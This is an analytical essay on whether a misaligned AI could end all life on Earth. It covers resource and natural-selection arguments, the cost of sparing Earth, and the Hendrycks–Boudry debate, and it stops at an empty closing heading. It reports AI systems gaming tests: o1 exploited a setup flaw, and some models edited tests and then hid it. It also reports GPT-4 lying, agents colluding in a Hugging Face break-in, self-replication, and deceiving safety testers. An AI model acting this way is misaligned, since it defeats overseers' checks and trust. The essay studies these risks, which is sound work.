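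The more basic doubt is whether anyone could build these machines. The chemist Richard Smalley, among others, argued that they could not work. Freitas thought they could, but he expected them to need a long and deliberate effort and considered an accidental origin highly unlikely. Bacteria are the closest existing equivalent, and the fastest take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves and can digest only certain foods.

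### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had previously worked towards creating mirror bacteria, warned against ever trying to do so. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread across many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans" (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). This is because immune systems, predators and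 most medicines recognise ordinary molecules by their shape. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) warns that mirror bacteria could evade all three and that containment could become impossible once the knowledge of how to make them had spread. It argues that prevention is the only reliable defence.

The danger remains uncertain. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients in the environment. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop said that natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism that could reproduce, and that experts still disagree about the risk. Two of the 38 scientists, writing for the health policy website Think Global Health, thought somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. AI might shorten that time.

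In an article on mirror bacteria in The Scientist, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman speaks of "widespread extinctions and major changes to habitats and food chains". The article's headline, *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, goes further than the scientists do. Such extinctions would be a catastrophe for animals and plants, but would fall far short of sterilising the Earth. Ordinary microbes don't have bodies for a mirror bacterium to infect, and those deep in the rock would be hard to reach. A mirror bacterium would also be a carbon-based cell, so if it somehow replaced every other organism, the Earth would still have biological life, though of an unfamiliar kind.

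### Which routes would reach the microbes?

| Route | What it would need | What would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained waste heat | Known physics, and thousands of times present power for thousands of years | Nothing, if it lasted long enough |
| Solar panels over the whole surface | Existing technology on an enormous scale | Microbes in rock, sediment and around vents |
| Dismantling the planet | Known physics, but technology nobody has | Nothing |
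| Self-copying machines that eat living matter | Technology nobody has, and which may be impossible | Microbes deep underground |
| Mirror bacteria | Technology nobody has yet | Most microbes, and many plants and animals |

Only two of these routes would sterilise the Earth, and both require an industry thousands of times larger than today's. They would take a very long time on a human scale unless the machines had already captured much of the Sun's output. Destroying complex life looks far easier. A machine economy that covered the land and sea with solar panels would do it with existing technology and without weapons. Anyone who puts a high probability on the end of all life, including microbes, therefore has to explain why machines would keep expanding on Earth long after complex life had died out.

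## Why would an AI destroy life instead of leaving it alone?

Most people who expect a superintelligence to destroy life think it would use up the sunlight, land and materials that organisms need while pursuing some other goal, and few think it would hate living things. Humans have driven many species extinct in this way without hating them.

### Does an AI want anything?

In January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction. Gowers (2026) recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everybody, and it wasn't clear that it had any. He now thinks his arguments from that period are among the first that come to mind and already have well-known replies, but he is still too uncertain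 to take a firm position.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares replied in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on a computer science blog, they accept that AI has no desires of its own but think people can reason about it as though it did. The reviewer questions whether people should reason this way, but doesn't doubt that a sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed.

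In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky points out that Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human, fights for every pawn without anything like human passion. It is just very good at steering games towards positions in which it wins. He and Soares say in their book that whether it "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that this is more than a question of words, because a being with real intentions may behave differently from a system without them. Boudry thinks that people who speculate about superintelligence will project the minds of evolved creatures onto machines unless they know what psychologists and biologists have learned about goals. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that an AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity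 because it has no mind.

The chess program Stockfish beats people without feeling anything, so Yudkowsky is right that a system can pursue an end without feelings. But Stockfish only chooses chess moves. It doesn't try to acquire more computers or stop people from switching it off, although both would help it win. The fear that AI could end life on Earth depends on an AI having goals about the wider world, and Stockfish is no evidence that such an AI will exist.

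Chatbots are a less clear case. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark asked ChatGPT why it kept ending its answers with a teaser. It replied that "want" was a figure of speech, but that there was "optimization pressure" behind its conversational tactics. A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence of how it works, but people have to deal with the teasers whatever they call the cause.

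### The argument from resources

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review what they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, the claim that under certain assumptions advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways. Applied to living things, the argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence steers the world towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything.
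2. It can achieve almost any outcome more fully, or more surely, with more matter and energy.
3. Organisms contain useful matter, occupy useful land and absorb useful sunlight.
4. The AI can therefore get more of what it is after by taking these things.
5. If it is indifferent to organisms, their deaths give it no reason to hold back.
6. So it takes what they need, and they die.

The claim that more matter and energy help with almost anything is part of a wider idea, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Clark lists four of them: staying switched on, protecting one's goals from change, gaining resources and improving one's abilities. Suppose an AI has the harmless goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible. It will find more if nobody turns it off and if it has more computers, which need metal, electricity and cooling.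 It could therefore clear a forest to build a data centre, even though its goal has nothing to do with forests.

*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that cared only about what happens inside computers might still disrupt the physical world to get resources. It compares this with mining. People evolved on the surface of the Earth and have few drives concerning what lies a hundred metres below it, but they dug enormous pits because they wanted things made from metal.

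Goals can conflict even when they look compatible. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if each wants as much control as possible over how things turn out, both have reason to seize the same resources. AI Impacts ties this to a particular kind of agent, the utility maximiser, which always does whatever it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of how good the world is.

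Many goals, such as only running one greenhouse well, would give an AI little use for the rest of the planet. Yudkowsky responds with a commercial argument and a technical one. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would consider it a failure and build another. Companies hope to sell systems that cure cancer, and a system that gives up easily won't do that.

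This is a good reason to expect AI systems to be persistent, but a persistent system need not have limitless goals. It could stop when its task is done, as a surgeon does at the end of an operation.

Yudkowsky argues that training might leave an AI with a hundred goals that nobody chose, and that if even one of them is open-ended, a little extra energy will always be of some use. A second argument is that even a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get its work done is to build another AI that isn't lazy. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger because it doesn't require every goal to be open-ended, but it does assume that the AI adds its goals together and pursues the total without limit. Nobody has shown whether trained systems end up like that.

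### How much is the biosphere worth?

Organisms would not make very good fuel. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which means roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. If this burned like wood, at about 18 million joules per kilogram, it would release:

1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg × 1.8 × 10⁷ J per kg ≈ 2 × 10²² joules

That would cover human energy use at today's rate for about 33 years. But the Earth receives the same amount of energy from sunlight about every 32 hours, and the whole Sun emits it in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An AI that could use the Sun's full output would therefore gain very little from this extra energy.

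People who make the resource argument reply that the AI could harvest the forests as well as the Sun's energy, provided that the forests yielded more than harvesting them used up. It could also kill the forests without harvesting them, by blocking their sunlight. Most organisms would be in more danger from living where the AI would build, or from needing light that it would collect, than from being harvested.

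Soares and others also argue that an AI might kill humans because, having built one superintelligence, they might build another with different goals that could become a serious rival. Monitoring eight billion people forever might be harder than killing them. A critic could answer that a superintelligence's own successors would threaten it more than anything humans could build. Either way, this argument gives an AI no reason to destroy other life, such as oak trees and bacteria, which will never build a rival.

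### From humans to the rest of nature

Forests could grow back over the cities after a nuclear war because the bombs would be gone, but a superintelligence would still be there after the last human died, competing with the forests for light and materials. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they mainly expect the AI to consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. They don't claim to be certain, and they compare the title of their book to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison.

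In an online discussion of whether nature would outlast humanity, the original poster argued that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy forests, oceans, fungi and bacteria as well as people, and might strip-mine the whole planet. The poster estimated that if the AI killed every human, nature's chance of surviving would be below 0.1 per cent. A commenter thought nature's death was plausible but not obvious, and put its chance of survival at about 1 per cent, partly because of doubts about their own reasoning.

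The last factor in the chain of probabilities is the chance that everything else dies once humans are gone. The writer puts it at more than 0.999 and the commenter at about 0.99. If either is right, AI is almost as likely to end all life as it is to kill all humans.

Both numbers are personal guesses, and both seem too confident. Microbes deep in the rock would probably survive anything short of dismantling the planet or heating it for thousands of years, so a figure of 99 per cent requires near certainty that the AI would go that far. It might instead move most of its industry into space and leave the bacteria alive. The writer was also thinking of an AI pursuing its own goals, and accepted that nature might survive if people used AI to commit mass murder. A company's pathogen would not harm most species. If "AI kills all humans" covers both kinds of disaster, the last factor should be lower.

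The commenter gave nature a much better chance of surviving, in the tens of per cent, if the AI killed most humans but not all of them. An AI that spares nature probably has some motive for doing so, and most such motives would also lead it to spare a few humans. Nature and some humans would therefore tend to survive together.

Suppose an AI kills most or all of humanity in 100 imagined cases. In 30 of them, it keeps a few people alive on a living planet. In the other 70, everyone dies, and nature survives in only one. Nature therefore survives in 31 per cent of all the cases, but in only 1.4 per cent of those in which everyone dies. The commenter allowed that an AI might kill every human and leave nature alone if it was too weak to take power safely while humans lived, but strong enough to kill them. Wildlife would pose no threat to such an AI.

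### Slight kindness

The resource argument assumes that the AI is completely indifferent to living things. An AI that cared about them even slightly might leave them something, much as humans would probably not exterminate every alien they met. One participant in these debates, who gave weight to such motives, guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 20 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and about a 40 per cent chance of killing more than half. They warned against relying on this.

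Today's chatbots learn from human writing and often express concern for people and animals, which is some evidence of slight kindness. People who expect AI to destroy life usually reply that a system can learn to predict what a caring person would say without caring. Even if it did care, it might value something only loosely related to human welfare, and a very powerful system could pursue that thing in ways that left no room for humans. This reply weakens the evidence but doesn't cancel it, because the same people would surely have counted callous chatbots in favour of their view, and so should count kind-sounding ones at least a little against it.

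Human behaviour towards other species supports both sides of the argument. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (If Anyone Builds It) observes that hardly anybody gives sugar to the nearest anthill, although it would cost next to nothing. But people do pay for nature reserves, and horses still exist a century after cars replaced them because some people like them, though there are far fewer than before. Gowers sees an odd link with animal welfare, in that the nicer humans are to animals, the easier it is to hope that an AI might be nice to humans, but he adds that this hope may not be realistic.

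### Trade

An AI might also gain from trading with humans, even if it did everything better than they do. Economists have known for two centuries that a country can gain from trading with a neighbour that does everything worse. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both foods faster. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

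The calculation assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. It compares trade with no trade, but not with conquest. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay, and many were slaughtered. Trade would protect life on Earth only if humans and other organisms could use the Earth's sunlight to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce by using that sunlight directly, which would be a strange coincidence.

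Law and fear keep people from robbing each other even when they would profit from it. But *AI Survival Stories*, in a reply to its critics, points out that deterrence works between states because each can do the other serious damage, and humans may be unable to threaten a superintelligence at all. If there were many AI systems of similar strength, they might agree on rules among themselves, which might also protect humans. They might instead compete for resources, in which case one system that took as much as it could might be enough to ruin the planet for everything else.

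A stranger version of the trade argument is that an AI that expects to meet powerful aliens one day might spare the Earth in case they care about it. The standard reply is that aliens would have countless other things to spend their resources on, and might be satisfied with scans of human brains. The AI could presumably also keep genetic records of other species without keeping the species alive.

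### Goals that leave room for life

An AI might place some value on nature itself. Many people value conservation, and a rough version of that aim might survive in an otherwise misaligned system. That goal may be easier to instil than the full range of human values, since "leave that planet alone" is fairly simple. Sparing one planet would also mean giving up only a tiny part of what such a system could eventually own.

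Even an AI that valued something like nature might not want the nature that exists. If it liked birdsong, it could play recordings instead of keeping birds. If it liked living things in general, it might prefer to replace the existing ones with organisms of its own design. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI with some preference about people would probably not satisfy it in a way that people would enjoy.

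The commenter in the discussion of nature's survival had a different objection, based on limits to how an AI would pursue its goals. Most human aims come with such limits. Someone who wants to win a race usually wants to win it without tripping the other runners. Training might give AI systems similar limits, such as a reluctance to damage whatever is already there. An AI like this would not create humans or elephants if there weren't any, but it would avoid destroying those it found.

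This seems to be the best of the objections, because an AI with such a limit only has to treat some methods as out of bounds, without having to love anything. But the limit would have to hold under pressure and cover more than humans and their property. A rule against harming people would indirectly protect some nature, since people need food and air and most of them like trees, but it wouldn't obviously protect animals such as worms.

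### What would it cost to spare the Earth?

Some people expect a superintelligence to ignore the Earth because the solar system has so much more to offer. The Earth does get very little of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc with the planet's radius R, and by the time the light has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of radius d:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ 4(1.50 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

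Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would never miss the money, but he would still need a reason to give it away.

The food energy that humans need is even smaller. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes far more sunlight than that, but an AI might find more efficient ways to feed them. It could therefore keep humans alive in sealed buildings with much less energy than the Earth's ecosystems need.

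Sparing life would mean giving up more than sunlight, because the AI would start out on the Earth. The planet holds about half the material in the inner planets and the Moon, and that half is already within reach. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI could boil away the oceans to cool its computers. Leaving the Earth's material and oceans alone would slow the AI down. If it wanted to expand into space, a delay would leave it fewer galaxies to reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant ones out of range.

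The price of delay is surprisingly high compared with the price of the light. The Sun has about five billion years left. Giving up the Earth's share of its light for that whole period would cost as much energy as the entire Sun emits in:

5 billion years ÷ 2.2 billion ≈ 2.3 years

An AI that planned to capture all the Sun's light would lose more by starting three years late than by letting sunlight reach the Earth forever. This assumes that the Sun's output stays constant and that the AI values energy equally whenever it arrives. People who say an AI would lose a negligible amount by sparing the Earth usually count only the lost sunlight.

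No one knows how long the delay would be. The AI could surround the Sun using material from Mercury instead of the Earth. Mercury alone has enough mass for a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit, with more than a kilogram of matter per square metre, and taking Mercury apart would need less than a hundredth of the energy needed to take the Earth apart. An AI that sent a small self-copying factory to Mercury might lose very little time by leaving the Earth alone.

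To spare life on Earth, an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would have to leave a gap for the sunlight. If Anyone Builds It explains that collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth would orbit faster than the Earth does, so the gap would drift away unless the AI kept adjusting it. The collectors would also give off infrared heat, which could cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. A civilisation that could enclose a star could presumably solve these engineering problems if it had a reason to.

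Put together, an AI that weighs costs and benefits spares the Earth if, by its own measure:

value of a living Earth > value of the light given up + value of the time lost + value of the extra work

A completely indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth however little it would give up by sparing it, because the left-hand side is zero. If the AI cares a little, the result depends mostly on the delay. Because the solar system is so large, slight kindness is more likely to be enough, but some kindness is still necessary.

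### What have AI systems actually done?

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but researchers can check whether existing systems use methods that nobody asked for. One well-known story about GPT-4 is weaker evidence of this than it sounds. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said on television that GPT-4 hired a human to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out robots, and lied about being visually impaired. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* reports that the researchers had told it to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight.

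A case from 2024 is better evidence. OpenAI gave its model o1 a computer-security exercise, but the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another weakness in the test setup and used it to start the program in a way that gave it the answer. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares described user reports that some AI systems, when asked to write code that passes a test, change the test instead. Users say that when told to stop, the systems apologise and then do it again less visibly. These reports are anecdotes, but programmers can easily check the behaviour they describe.

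The largest case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

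Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, thinks this went most of the way towards an attempted takeover. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, notes two important differences, which are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control. He blames training that rewards high scores. Systems learn to cheat to get them, and sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. TechCentral.ie describes this as only a simulation of thought copied from hacker games, combined with terrible security.

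Both readings could be partly right. Imitation may explain where the agents got their methods, and Christiano's account of training may explain why they kept going. Either way, they went far beyond their instructions to get something useful to them, as instrumental convergence would predict. Stockfish has never done this, because it only chooses moves within a chess game.

But their goal was narrow, and METR's findings don't suggest that they were seeking ever more energy or equipment. Harming living things wouldn't have improved their score either, so the incident is not evidence of indifference or hostility to life. To test for either, researchers would have to give AI systems simulated tasks that can be finished faster by harming organisms, and count how often the systems do so.

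## Would natural selection favour AI systems that harm life?

The argument from resources applies only to an AI that already has far-reaching goals. If AI systems came under natural selection, nobody would have to give them such goals. Systems that happened to grab computing power or resist deletion would leave more copies, and after enough rounds of copying, most systems would behave this way. Some biologists and AI researchers think this process may soon begin. Others think developers control which systems get copied about as firmly as dog breeders control which dogs breed.

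### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), director of the Center for AI Safety, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions: variation, inheritance and unequal spread. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so they will probably use many systems rather than one. Developers make new systems by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before. People also adopt some systems more than others. Web browsers already change in this way, although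 they don't reproduce. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft replaced Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of any trait changes between generations:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w across the population, and Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its copies. Cov stands for covariance and E for average. The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures changes that happen during copying, such as mutations or, for AI, retraining by engineers. The equation applies to software just as it does to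 plants and household appliances, so it can't be used on its own to determine whether selection or engineering will have the larger effect on AI.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour dishonest AI systems even if nobody wants them. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so in the long run it will probably earn more, and other companies will copy it or lose business to it. Human checks on AI take time and money, so companies will tend to drop them once a system has gone months without a mistake. Governments face the same pressure when a rival country uses more effective AI.

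A small advantage is enough if there are many generations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 per cent of AI agents cut corners, and that people copy those agents 10 per cent more often than the rest. The ratio of corner-cutters to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation:

ratio after n generations = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

Corner-cutters become the majority after 49 generations. That would take more than 1,200 years in humans but only about four years in software that developers replace every month. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could eventually go through millions of generations in one human lifetime.

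### What "selfish" means for a machine

Hendrycks takes the word "selfish" from biology, where it describes behaviour that spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends anything. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that feels nothing towards the ants it infects, but it makes them climb blades of grass, where grazing animals eat them and become the fluke's next hosts.

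Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" quite broadly. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, a definition that would also cover a combine harvester. Narrower traits, such as deceiving people, gathering power and resisting shutdown, are more worrying, and Hendrycks argues that selection can favour these as well. People are more likely to switch off an AI system that is easy to switch off than one built into a company's daily operations, so the second is more likely to remain.

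He expects such systems to displace humans because they would have so many advantages. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, software can copy itself perfectly, and very large numbers of AI systems could work together. He also doubts that the forces that make animals cooperate would protect people. Animals often help those who can repay them, but people would have little to offer a far more capable machine. Animals also help their relatives, and biologists have a rule for when natural selection favours this:

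relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Humans and AI systems share no ancestry, so the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule is about zero. Hendrycks says that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that people would not enjoy being treated the way cows are.

He considers whether very intelligent systems might simply become moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them. Even a sincerely moral AI might replace all biological life with digital minds if it believed that it should create as much pleasure as possible. This argument bears more directly on the end of life than any other part of his paper, but it does not depend on natural selection.

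The argument about relatives treats AI systems as one side in a contest between species, the kind of picture Nugen criticises. It is often unclear what would even count as an individual AI system. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Eric Drexler, the engineer behind the "gray goo" warning, points out that one AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a single task and then vanish. Hendrycks could answer that selection doesn't need species, since useful pieces of software can spread by themselves. That supports the claim that selfish traits spread, but not the claim that AI systems would side with each other against people.

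### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define the term as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo natural selection. They think such systems could bring about a new major evolutionary transition, the kind of rare change that produced complex cells.

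In what three researchers call the breeder scenario, people decide which AI systems to copy, as farmers decide which cows to breed from. Programmers have worked this way for decades. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes AutoML-Zero, a system that started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas in machine learning. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems compete in an open environment without anyone deciding which to copy, and those that spread, persist or steal resources become common because those abilities work there. The researchers consider catastrophe less likely in the breeder scenario.

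The researchers don't think breeding AI is safe, though, because developers breed for intelligence, which would help an AI escape human control, whereas farmers breed cows for milk yield, which doesn't help a cow escape. They also argue that imperfect control makes the problem worse over time. Pesticide kills the most vulnerable insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Similarly, deleting most runaway AI systems would leave the ones that were hardest to find. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an evolving AI would not need superhuman intelligence to do harm, just as the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain.

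### Evolution inside a computer

The claim that selfishness arises by default in an ecosystem rests partly on experiments with software. More than 30 years ago the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray set them no task. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only pressure was to copy quickly, so the programs became shorter.

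Then parasites appeared, which were programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that some hosts became immune, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and eventually groups of programs cooperated. Cheats then invaded these groups. Ray had not programmed any of this behaviour into the system.

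Avida, a later platform, gives each program its own protected memory. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains that Avida's programs still meet the requirements for evolution. Researchers can reward the programs for solving logic problems. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together, the conflict repeatedly produced more complex abilities.

*Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) found that the tasks in a digital environment shaped how programs copied themselves, and that self-copying changed how the programs evolved to solve the tasks. If larger AI systems behaved similarly, developers who select for problem-solving might also change how the systems reproduce.

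These experiments are good evidence that evolution works in software and that cheating can arise without anyone designing it. They are of little use for judging the danger to people, because Tierra's programs were tiny, ran in a sealed environment and could not have benefited from harming anyone. Ray also deliberately removed people from the selection process, so Tierra cannot establish whether AI developers are likely to lose control of selection.

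### Why AI could evolve faster than animals

AI systems could inherit what their predecessors learned, unlike a blacksmith's children, who don't inherit his strong arms. This is possible because a model stores its skills as numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly. *Instrumental succession* draws the same comparison for language models, which absorb the wording people use most often and so start with habits that humans had to learn.

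AI systems could also evolve by borrowing existing code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from other bacteria instead of waiting for a useful mutation. A language model can draw on huge libraries of public code and reason about which piece would help, so this kind of evolution would be more like a search than a series of random changes.

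The three researchers therefore want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI. A human would have to approve any step an AI took to deploy or host itself. Developers would track where each modification to a model came from, as breeders keep pedigrees, and would routinely test for deception to stop deceptive systems from spreading. They want control to be complete because of the pesticide argument, but that would be very hard to achieve for models that anyone can already download.

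### Dogs, not wolves

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* in reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but say that dog breeding does too. According to an article on the website Human Progress, breeders put down dogs that attack people, or don't let them have puppies, so centuries of selection have made dogs friendlier. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals because breeders wanted them to be.

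Boudry and Friederich think the important difference between wild evolution and engineering is how much foresight each involves. Wild evolution mostly makes small changes without foresight, whereas engineers make large changes on purpose, can predict some of the effects and discard designs they dislike. In terms of the Price equation, engineers choose much of Δz and most of w.

They also point out that developers borrow so freely from each other's systems that lines of descent mix, which weakens natural selection. This offers limited reassurance, because bacteria also swap genes freely and still evolve resistance that doctors struggle to overcome.

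If developers act as breeders in the example of the corner-cutting agents, catching and scrapping a share d of the corner-cutters in each generation, the ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d) each time. It shrinks once d is above one eleventh, or about 9 per cent, so developers could keep the trait rare without catching every bad system. This supports Boudry and Friederich, but the calculation treats d as fixed. If some agents are better than others at hiding what they do, they will survive the culling more often, and d will fall. The PNAS researchers make this point about breeding for intelligence.

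Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have selected chess programs for intelligence for decades without making them any harder to control. But a program like Stockfish only chooses moves, so it has none of the many ways that an AI agent that writes code and uses the internet could become harder to control.

The PNAS researchers also object that nobody controls AI breeding centrally. Companies may select for obedience, but social media platforms may then select for attention-grabbing systems, and criminals for systems that evade security filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one, as when thousands of medieval farmers each chose their own seed. He says any harm would come from human intentions, like the harm from cigarettes. He is right that this is not blind selection, but a criminal who bred software to copy itself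 and avoid detection would be breeding the same traits that Boudry fears in escaped systems.

Calling AI systems "domesticated" cannot settle the question, because biologists disagree about what the word means. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject the common definition of domestic species as those that humans control. House cats fit that definition poorly, since many choose their own mates.

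### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stood by their warning. They argued that when some experts think society could collapse, governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objected that caution also does harm, and that opposition to nuclear power led to many deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. These arguments are about how to respond to the risk and provide no evidence about its size.

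Their argument about testing is more useful. Breeders of complex AI don't understand its inner workings and can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failure. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If people then used the system a billion times, it could fail 300,000 times. Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a flaw in software is present in every copy, so it can harm many more people at once than a vicious dog can.

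Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to become able to replicate. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. He argues that a moth whose wings mimic something else survives because it fools predators, whereas a language model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

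That is probably true of a chatbot's ordinary conversations, but it seems wrong about testing. If a developer retrains the models that fail a safety test and releases those that pass, a model that passes by misleading the testers leaves more copies than one that fails honestly. Boudry notes elsewhere that companies select against deception when they find it, but the danger is the deception they miss.

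### Who decides which models people copy?

At present, people decide which AI systems are kept and copied. A company that keeps a model on its own computers decides when to release, change or retire it. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, users decide which versions to copy. Neither side in the PNAS exchange points to a population of AI systems already reproducing outside human control.

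The hardest case to classify is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The PNAS researchers think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends mainly on its scores on programming tests that people chose. He seems to be right, since the experimenters could change which agents succeed by changing the tests.

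Human control over copying would matter much less if AI systems could copy themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested some of the abilities this would require, and the success rate of leading models rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The tests covered separate parts of self-replication in simplified, controlled settings, and the Institute did not claim that a model could copy itself in the real world.

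The gap between parts and whole can be large. If a full escape took six steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all six less than 5 per cent of the time:

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047

However, software can try again. A model that could make 100 independent attempts without anyone stopping it would be about 99 per cent likely to succeed at least once, so the risk depends heavily on whether someone notices the early failures.

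Müller and colleagues cite two newer experiments. In a 2025 preprint, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in one from 2026, models broke into other computers through security flaws and copied themselves there. Yet according to The Brighter Side of News, they had written in their April paper that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. One of the experiments was already a year old by then, so by "full" they presumably meant that the copies must also keep themselves running.

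A commenter on Boudry's essay saw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a form of self-preservation and replication. But the attack took place over a weekend, and natural selection requires copies that survive, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying seen so far did not come from evolution, but they argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

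### When would domestication end?

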